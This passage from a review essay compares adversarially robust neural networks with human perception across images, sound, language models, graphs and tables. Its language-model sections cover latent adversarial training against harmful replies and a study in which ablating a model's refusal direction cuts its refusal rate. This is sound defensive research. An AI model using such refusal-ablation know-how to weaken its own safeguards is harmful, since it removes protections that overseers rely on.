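The earlier stage could be the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a late layer changed the object's pose or the number of objects. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, maximising the pixel difference moved images an average Euclidean distance of 271, about twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, while the output unit lost only about a third of its activation.

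Tausani and colleagues then showed such images to 25 people for a twentieth of a second each, followed by noise, and asked them to choose from 12 categories. People recognised images from the robust network more easily than images from the ordinary one, but the gap narrowed with depth. With the robust network's images, they did best on the pixel version and worst on the late-layer version, while with the ordinary network's images they did best on the late-layer version.

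This matters for feature visualisation, which shows the images that activate a unit most. People classified such images from the robust network about as accurately as they classified photographs. Someone who looked only at those images would conclude that the robust network represents cups almost as people do. But the late-layer images also activate the same unit, and people have more trouble finding a cup in them.

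The results for ordinary networks seem to contradict those from metamers, where later stages gave less recognisable images. The two methods have different objectives and build images differently. Feather and colleagues adjusted pixels freely, while Tausani and colleagues used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures. The generator may have hidden some of the stranger patterns that the ordinary network responds to.

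The norm used in training may matter too. The gap narrowed for a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, but for one trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the images stayed easy to recognise or became easier with depth. However, the observers in the $\ell_\infty$ test were other $\ell_\infty$-trained networks, which might share the tested network's quirks.

### Changing what people report

Metamers show what a network ignores. Researchers can also compare networks with people by changing what a network responds to and seeing whether people respond too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, started with photographs from nine broad animal categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. They altered the photographs with PGD to move a ResNet-50's answer either away from the right category or to a chosen one. They then collected answers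 from 119 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

The largest $\ell_2$ budget in the main comparison was 30, enough to change every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. This is much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising an object.

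Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes designed on an ordinary network had little effect on people. With changes designed on a network that had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had almost no effect.

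The method also worked on photographs from outside ImageNet, with people choosing the target for 51% to 55% of them. When it started from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were not convincing. People had to pick one of nine animals, so a vague hint of fur in an otherwise meaningless picture could decide their answer. This is less of a concern for photographs, which start with a clearly visible animal of another kind.

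These results are strong evidence that robust networks share some features with people. The changes were ten times as large as those used in training, so nothing in the training procedure guaranteed that people would respond to them. But the match was incomplete. People needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers shifted equally often. Training with a budget of 1 gave a weaker effect on people, and a budget of 10 was less efficient than a budget of 3. Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks steered people's answers much less effectively than those trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

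Attacks can change what people see even at budgets that researchers usually treat as harmless. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 74% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255. In a small study, they asked people to label attacked images that had fooled the network. They estimated that people would label only about 90% of the attacked test images correctly, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fit. A network that gives the same answer as a person on such an image can still be marked wrong, so some of the remaining gap between robust networks and perfect scores is due to flaws in the test.

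### Comparisons with visual cortex

Gaziv and colleagues had reason to expect that people would respond. Earlier recordings suggested that single sites in primate visual cortex are about as sensitive to small, targeted image changes as single units in the deep layers of a robust network. Robust networks had also correctly predicted which tiny changes would affect the recorded sites. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues later used changes to natural images to control the activity of groups of neurons in non-human primates (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025).

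The evidence for human brains is more indirect. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. For brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies and places, they predicted the response of each small piece of tissue from a weighted sum of a network's activations. They tested 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones, and all of them predicted the responses about equally well.

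An attacker could move an ordinary network's prediction for a face photograph to the far end of the range using a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, too faint for people to detect in a pilot test. Shuffling the perturbation removed nearly all of its effect. Predictions from adversarially trained networks were much more stable under attack.

McNeal and Ratan Murty take this stability as a sign that robust networks are closer to the brain. But part of the stability follows from the training, because a weighted sum of stable activations will usually be stable too. Nobody scanned people while they looked at the perturbed images, so it remains an assumption that the real face area's response would have stayed the same. The tests on other networks are more informative. Perturbations designed on ordinary networks mostly failed to affect other networks' predictions, while those designed on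 robust networks carried over better and changed the images in recognisable ways.

Predicting brain responses to normal photographs is evidently a weak test of whether a network sees as people do. Feather and colleagues compared 26 networks' scores on standard measures of this prediction with how recognisable the networks' metamers were to people. The correlations were at most modest, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. A network can respond to photographs much as the brain does and still respond to unrecognisable static as it would to a photograph.

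### Images on which robust networks disagree

The experiments so far mostly compared robust networks with ordinary ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used controversial stimuli to compare robust networks with each other and with people. These are images designed to make two networks confidently give different answers, so at least one network must be wrong by human standards. This makes them a harder test than normal photographs, on which most good networks agree.

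In earlier work with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified an image differently. Images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable. Such images revealed a fault in the networks but little about where they place the boundary between two real categories. Reznik and colleagues therefore built their images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that tends to produce pictures of objects.

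They assigned one category, say lion, to the first network and another, say race car, to the second. An evolutionary search then adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator's picture $x$, so as to minimise

$$-\log p_1(\text{lion}\mid x)-\log p_2(\text{race car}\mid x) .$$

This is close to zero only if the first network assigns a probability near 1 to "lion" and the second does the same for "race car". Four networks form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign a different one of the eight categories to each network in a pair. Keeping the three most controversial images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

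Each image went to 10 of the 60 participants, who had unlimited time to choose between the two categories and say how sure they were. The table shows how often each network's answer matched a person's on the images that targeted it. All four networks had been adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the same budget used to measure attacked accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people |
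|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

None of these agreement figures differs significantly from 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous to classify. Even when all ten people chose the same category, the networks' answers matched theirs only 45% to 55% of the time. For answers people marked as certain, the range was 48% to 53%.

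Taking confidence into account changed the results only a little. If a network is wrong mainly when it is unsure, a score that gives more weight to confident answers should show some agreement. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly but significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

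### Why chance was not inevitable

Part of this result comes from the design. Each image has two target networks that give opposite answers, so every human response agrees with exactly one of them. Agreement across the four networks therefore had to average about 50%.

The four networks' scores had to average 50%, but individual scores could be higher or lower. If one network had drawn its categories as people do, people would have chosen its classification whenever it differed from another network's. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's probabilities and who disagreed with each other about as much as the real participants did. That network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images targeting it, which would leave the other three at about 38%. The experiment could therefore have identified a network that matched human judgments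 better than the other three, but it found none.

The figures near 50% come from a search for images on which two networks disagreed, so they don't measure how often robust networks generally agree with people. Reznik and colleagues got a fairer estimate by testing each of the four networks on images made with the other three. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%.

The study also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Every network was below the 81.3% agreement between two people who saw the same image. Two of these networks agreed with each other on only 67.2% of images, about as often as they agreed with participants.

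Across the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's agreement with people and its robustness (accuracy under attack), its accuracy on normal photographs or its size. As with metamers, the sample is too small to rule out a weak link.

The large difference between targeted and untargeted images suggests that much of the mismatch is specific to each network, as Feather and colleagues found with metamers. A person might also have quirks that nobody else shares. Testing this would require searching for images that fool one particular person, which is hard without access to that person's brain activity. The comparison with the 17 untargeted networks avoids this problem because nobody designed the images to fool either those networks or the participants.

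The study has two limits. All 21 networks were trained for the same $\ell_\infty$ threat model, while the strongest effects on people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments came from $\ell_2$ training. The experiment shows that the best robust networks of this type are still far from matching people, but it included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people.

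### The size of the set a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of how a network can be robust around photographs and still disagree with people about other images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with high confidence. They made samples of this set from random noise and measured how many directions the samples spread out in.

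To do this, they computed the variance of the samples along each of their main directions, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$, and combined these into the participation ratio

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2} .$$

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $d=3^2/3=3$. If one has a variance of 1 and the other two have 0.1 each, $d=1.2^2/1.02\approx1.4$, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

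The CIFAR-10 figures given earlier are participation ratios. They were about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 10 for photographs of one class. For the most robust networks, the average over classes was about 250. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave the same order but a smaller gap, with about 150 for the most robust networks and just over 20 for photographs. Adversarial training had closed much of the gap between networks and photographs, though no network had been trained to close it.

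Even 250 directions leave room for a vast range of images. A region twice as wide as another in each of 250 directions has more than 10^75 times the volume. Robust networks vary in fewer ways than ordinary ones, but their main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than random directions would.

The number of directions also affects how close an arbitrary image is to the set. Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a term for the ellipsoid's size, the expected squared distance from a random image is

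$$\frac{D-d}{6} .$$

Each direction in which the set can't extend adds about 1/6, so the total is 510 for $d=10$, 470 for $d=250$ and only 2 for $d=3{,}060$. The size term raises the last figure to about 50, still much less than the 512 expected between two random images. An attacker therefore has to move very little to reach the "cat" set of an ordinary network. Measured distances in 18 real networks followed the same trend.

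The recognisable samples came from the classes with the fewest directions, $d$. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these were deer, dogs and horses, with $d$ between 80 and 140. In one with 60% robust accuracy, dogs and horses were recognisable, with $d$ about 300. A third network had a substantial 43% robust accuracy, but $d$ ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across its classes, and its samples all looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples by eye, so the pattern still needs to be tested with human observers.

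The result could also depend partly on the sampling method. A small change to an image is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the samples still look like the noise they started from and vary in almost as many directions. This is still a failure of the network, but the exact number applies to the images this search finds, and a search that started from photographs would find different ones.

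The same pattern appears with larger images and other kinds of training. The value was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which is trained to pair pictures with text, matched an equally wide range of images to "a photo of a bedroom" and to a string of random letters.

### How both results can hold

A person might tell cows from horses by their horns and body shape, while a robust network uses horns and grass. Painting horns on a horse in a meadow could then lead both to label it "cow". An experiment like that of Gaziv and colleagues would rightly count this as a success, because the person and the network share a feature. But the person would still label a cow on a beach "cow", and the network may not. An experiment that looks for disagreements will find pictures like this one, even if they are rare among photographs.

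Steering people's answers therefore requires only some shared features, whereas agreeing on controversial images requires the same features, weighted similarly and leading to similar answers when they conflict. Reznik and colleagues accept that robust networks share important sensitivities with people and other primates. They cite a 2026 study in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over primate neurons than ordinary networks did. They claim that large disagreements about what belongs in a category can exist despite these shared sensitivities.

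They attribute the disagreements to the limited reach of adversarial training, which fixes the network's answer within a small distance of each training photograph but does not directly constrain it further away. The generator's pictures could be any distance from those photographs, and people still classified them consistently. The explanation fits the measurements by Salvatore and colleagues of huge sets of accepted images, most of which are far from any photograph.

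Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the changes that steered people's answers were ten times as large as the training budget. Among Tausani and colleagues' images from a robust network, people also most easily recognised those whose pixels had changed most. The kind of change seems to matter more than its size in pixels. Adversarial training teaches a network about small pixel changes, and this evidently carries over to larger changes in brightness and contrast, but less well to the changes in pose and composition that come from altering its deeper layers.

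Further adversarial training may not bring networks closer to human judgments, since more robust networks did not match those judgments better. Tausani and colleagues suggest training directly on invariant images, labeled by whether people accept them. Reznik and colleagues suggest classifiers that also learn what the images of each class look like. A network that has learned what cats look like has a basis for rejecting static, even far from any training photograph. On digits and CIFAR-10, classifiers of this kind predicted people's answers to controversial images better than ordinary ones did, but nobody has yet tested whether they do so on ImageNet.

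## Language models and data other than images

Adversarial training suits photographs because changes that are small by the usual norms also happen to be hard for people to see. This is why Engstrom and colleagues expected robust features to be more human-like.

Other kinds of data have no ready measure of change that matches perception this well. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one word and reverses the meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. In a graph, a set of nodes and the links between them, removing one link can split the network in two or make no practical difference. Researchers can still limit the size of a change and train against the worst one within that limit, but there is no guarantee that people would ignore the changes it allows.

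Cresswell's references give only weak support for the claim that robust features match human perception less well outside images. The two cited for the contrast with images are a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang on adversarial examples for reading-comprehension systems and a 2018 paper by Carlini and Wagner on targeted attacks on speech-to-text. A successful attack shows that a system relies on something fragile, but not which features it would use after robust training or whether anyone would recognise them.

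Cresswell adds that adversarial training in such domains can produce unexplainable behaviour and less faithful explanations, citing a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues on explaining adversarially trained convolutional networks in engineering. None of the three titles mentions tables or graphs. The claim is a reasonable guess, but experiments with listeners suggest the opposite for sound.

### Sound

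Changes with a small norm are more likely to be noticeable in audio than in images. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes that people can often hear norm-limited changes to audio that are large enough to alter a network's answer. If human-like features depended on a close match between the norm and human perception, adversarial training should help less for audio than for images.

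Feather and colleagues studied robust training in networks that recognise spoken words. The networks begin with a fixed model of the inner ear, which turns the sound wave into a cochleagram, a record of how strong each frequency is at each moment. An attacker can alter either the wave or the cochleagram, and training against either attack made the networks robust.

They then made metamers, here sounds that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a recording of a word, and played them to 20 people for each of two architectures. People generally recognised more words in metamers from networks trained against adversarial attacks on the waveform than in those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes gave no such benefit. Lucky guesses were a worry with the 16 picture categories, but they can't explain much of this result, because a random guess among the 793 possible words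 would be right about 0.1% of the time.

The image result therefore carries over to at least one other kind of data, even though the norm fits perception less well there. This is some evidence against the idea that the result depends on that fit. In *Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023), a McGovern Institute news article about the study, Feather says of adversarial training that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

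Another listening test, in *Dompteur* (2021), compared attacks on a standard speech recogniser with attacks on a hardened version. Participants rated the sound quality of the attacked recordings, and their ratings showed that attacks on the hardened version had become audible. This is weaker evidence about features than the metamers provide, because a person may hear an attack as hiss without hearing anything like the word the attacker wanted. Asking listeners which word they hear in the attacked recordings would be the closest equivalent of the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues.

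In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) compared how well two networks predict brain responses to sound. One was an ordinary word-recognition network, and the other was trained against $\ell_2$ changes to the cochleagram. They predicted the response of each small piece of auditory cortex from a weighted sum of one layer's activations, using earlier brain scans of 30 people. The two networks were about equally accurate for natural sounds because their predictions for those sounds were almost identical.

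To separate the networks, they synthesised sounds for which the predictions would be unrelated. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two networks' predictions for piece $i$ of the cortex, they adjusted the sounds to minimise

$$\sum_i\Big(\mathrm{cov}(p_i,q_i)^2+\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{var}(p_i)-V_i\big]^2+\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{var}(q_i)-V_i\big]^2\Big).$$

The first term pushes the covariance of the predictions towards zero. The other terms push the variance of each network's predictions towards a target $V_i$, set at five times the variance for natural sounds to give the scanner a strong signal.

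Skrill and colleagues played the resulting sounds to six new people in a scanner. The robust network predicted their brain responses slightly better than it had for natural sounds, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In a later and fuller account, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) report a substantial advantage for the robust network in every brain region they tested.

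This fills a gap left by McNeal and Ratan Murty, who never scanned anyone looking at their altered images. I would still interpret it cautiously. An ordinary network's predictions are easy to manipulate, so the search may have separated the two networks mainly by exploiting this weakness. Brain responses did not follow those changes, which is evidence in favour of the robust network. But it doesn't tell us how the two would compare on unusual sounds that nobody had optimised, and the scans did not measure what people understood.

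### Perturbing activations instead of words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack can change an embedding by a small fraction, such as 1%, which isn't possible with the word itself. Elimadi trained the robust copies of GPT-2 Small against attacks that could move each token's embedding by up to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.

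Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model. Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024, hoping to protect against failures for which they had no example inputs. Write $f(x)$ for the activations at some layer when the model reads the text $x$, and $g$ for the rest of the model. In a version for teaching a model to decline harmful requests, each training prompt comes with a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$, and training solves

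$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2<\epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model assigns a reply high probability. The inner step computes a change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to undo the effect. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes an implementation in which the changes have a length below 6 and apply to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24. Each search takes 16 steps of projected gradient descent.

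The argument about human perception does not apply to latent adversarial training. A change of length 6 to the activations at layer 16 usually does not correspond to any sentence a person could read, so nobody can say whether a person would ignore it. If latent adversarial training makes a model's features easier to recognise, it must do so for some other reason.

Latent adversarial training can also damage the model. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Personality Alignment* that Llama 2's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24% to 8% after this training, and Llama 3's from 75% to 46%. They measured behaviour and did not examine features, but any study of the features has to consider that a simpler representation might belong to a less capable model.

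In Elimadi's second task, GPT-2 Small completes a range of years with a year later than the starting one. After adversarial training, 36% fewer sparse-autoencoder features were active at the relevant words, but the model also became worse at the task. The difference between the probabilities of valid and invalid years fell from 0.67 to 0.44, so Elimadi doesn't treat this as an independent test. The name-completion task is better evidence because performance held up. In that task, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution in the robust model, compared with 343 in the ordinary one.

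### How a model represents refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of what latent adversarial training does inside a model. Earlier work had found that chat models represent the refusal of a request largely along a single direction in their activations. Abbas and colleagues expected the noise of latent adversarial training to spread this representation over more directions.

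Researchers compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. One had only its original safety training. The other two were trained further, one with perturbed embeddings and the other with perturbed activations at layer 4. The researchers fed each model 100 pairs of instructions, each pair containing a harmful and a harmless instruction, and computed the difference between the activations for the two.

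Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of these differences. A single direction would account for all of the differences if all 100 pointed the same way, but only a small part of them if they pointed in unrelated ways.

| Training | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49% | 5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% |
| Perturbed activations | 54% | 20% |

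The representation became more concentrated, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of the change was in the second direction, whose share grew about fourfold. Training on perturbed embeddings had no such effect, so where the attack acts seems to matter a great deal.

It is less clear that the model's refusals came to rely more on these directions. Abbas and colleagues tested this by removing each model's main direction, computed from its own activations, and measuring how often the model still refused. The rate was 17% after latent adversarial training and 20% with the original training, with overlapping confidence intervals. The model trained on perturbed embeddings still refused 38% of the time, so its refusals apparently depended less on a single direction.

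Greater concentration also doesn't show that the directions are more meaningful. The harmful examples in the study include a request to exploit software, and the harmless ones include a request for health tips. Such instructions differ in topic and style as well as in harmfulness, and the directions may reflect any of these differences. Abbas and colleagues say they are uncertain what the directions mean. Nobody showed people examples of text along the second direction to see whether they could name what it represents. The study used only one model and one set of instructions, so it's unclear how general the effect is.

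### Explanations that change with the wording

People often explain a language model's activations by listing the active sparse-autoencoder features, each labelled with the kind of text that activates it. These explanations can be unstable in the same way as saliency maps. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much replacing or adding a single token changes the active features.

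They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B, with short texts such as news headlines and film reviews. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features, the overlap between two texts is

$$\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k} .$$

A single well-chosen token reduced the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30%. A different token could nearly double the overlap with a chosen text on an unrelated subject.

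The model's own activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the classifier missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and usually less than 2 points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the explanation is fragile even where the model is stable.

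I think this is partly right. The classifier checks only whether one broad property survived, so it would miss smaller changes in what the model represents. A single token is also a large part of a headline of five to ten tokens. Li and colleagues assume that a few edits change the meaning only a little, but this is false for a word like "not". When the new token changes the meaning, a faithful explanation should change too.

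Their test with synonyms avoids most of this difficulty. They asked another language model for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was only 66% to 73%, even though they had not searched for words that would reduce it. But none of the individual features they had picked out as the most or least active switched on or off. The strongest features seem fairly stable under ordinary rewording, and much of the instability may come from the weaker ones.

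Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, explain why weaker features would be unstable. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose $k=2$ and three features score 3.00, 1.01 and 1.00, so the first two are active. If a paraphrase lowers the second score by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second, and the explanation includes a different concept although the activations have barely changed.

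They measured a feature's sensitivity, which despite its name is a good thing to have. It is the probability that a feature active on one text stays active on a paraphrase:

$$S_i=\mathbb{E}_{x:\,i\text{ active}}\;\mathbb{P}\big[i\text{ active on a paraphrase of }x\big] .$$

For GPT-2, they varied both $k$ and the total number of features. Among rare features (active 0.5% to 5% of the time), average sensitivity fell from 0.65 at $k=32$ to 0.50 at $k=128$. The total number of features made almost no difference. In a related comparison, sensitivity stayed above 0.95 for features active at least half the time. The position of the cutoff explains much of this. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

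Reconstruction error fell as $k$ rose, so an autoencoder can describe the activations more accurately while its rare features become less dependable. A training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. This objective improves only the explanation of the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Some of the lost features may also have been correct to switch off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a rare feature can represent a particular word or sentence structure, and such a feature should switch off when the paraphrase removes what it represents.

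Neither group tested adversarially trained language models. Elimadi did, but compared features on fixed prompts, so it is still unknown whether robust training makes such features steadier under rewording. None of these studies asked people whether the features of a robust language model are easier to understand than those of an ordinary one, which is the most important question for human meaning. An inexpensive test could show people the texts that activate a feature most, then check whether they can predict which new texts will activate it.

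### Graphs

Graph neural networks usually work by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for example, each node might be a scientific paper, with the words it contains as features and citations as links. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made metamers for such networks by starting with random node features or random links and adjusting them until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of a real graph.

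A short calculation shows why many metamers should exist. Suppose a node's combined input has $d$ numbers, and the layer's output responds to changes in only $r$ independent directions. The input can then change in

$$d-r$$

directions with almost no effect, at least for very small changes. With 1,000 word features and a layer of 64 units, $r$ can't exceed 64, so at least 936 directions are free. This doesn't make the network bad at its task, because a useful classifier has to ignore a lot. What matters is whether it ignores the right things.

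Xu and colleagues found extreme invariance in several standard architectures. Metamers from deeper layers differed more from the original graph, as with images and sounds. Changes to the architecture and training only partly reduced this invariance.

To judge whether an invariance is appropriate, they combined the similarity $s$ between the original and the new node features with the share $m$ of nodes that keep their predicted label:

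$$s\,m+(1-s)(1-m) .$$

If the features are very different ($s=0.1$) and every label stays the same ($m=1$), the score is 0.1, which counts as a failure. One weakness of the score is that at $s=0.5$ it is always 0.5, whatever happens to the labels.

A bigger difficulty is that $s$, the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, replaces the human observers used in the image and sound experiments. Xu and colleagues use it because people can't read high-dimensional node features. But replacing every word in a paper with a synonym would make the cosine similarity low, even though a reader would say the paper was about the same thing. The study shows that graph networks treat numerically different inputs as the same, but without human readers it can't show that the networks disagree with people.

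### Tables

Threat models are hard to define for tables, even though every column already has a name that people understand, because the effect of a perturbation budget depends on each column's units. Suppose a linear model scores loan applicants partly by income, with a weight of 0.1 per thousand euros. If the table records income in thousands of euros, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 can shift the score by 0.1. If it records income in euros, the equivalent weight is 0.0001, so the same budget shifts the score by only 0.0001.

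Adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it might discard income in the first table and keep it in the second. Whether income counts as a robust feature would then depend on the units used to record it. Rescaling every column to the same spread removes this dependence, but it assumes that a typical difference in age is as easy to fake as a typical difference in income. A better budget would be based on what applicants can change or misreport.

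Altmeyer and colleagues tested their counterfactual training on real tabular data, but they judged plausibility by numerical distance, without asking people. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people understand robustly trained models of tabular data any better than ordinary ones.
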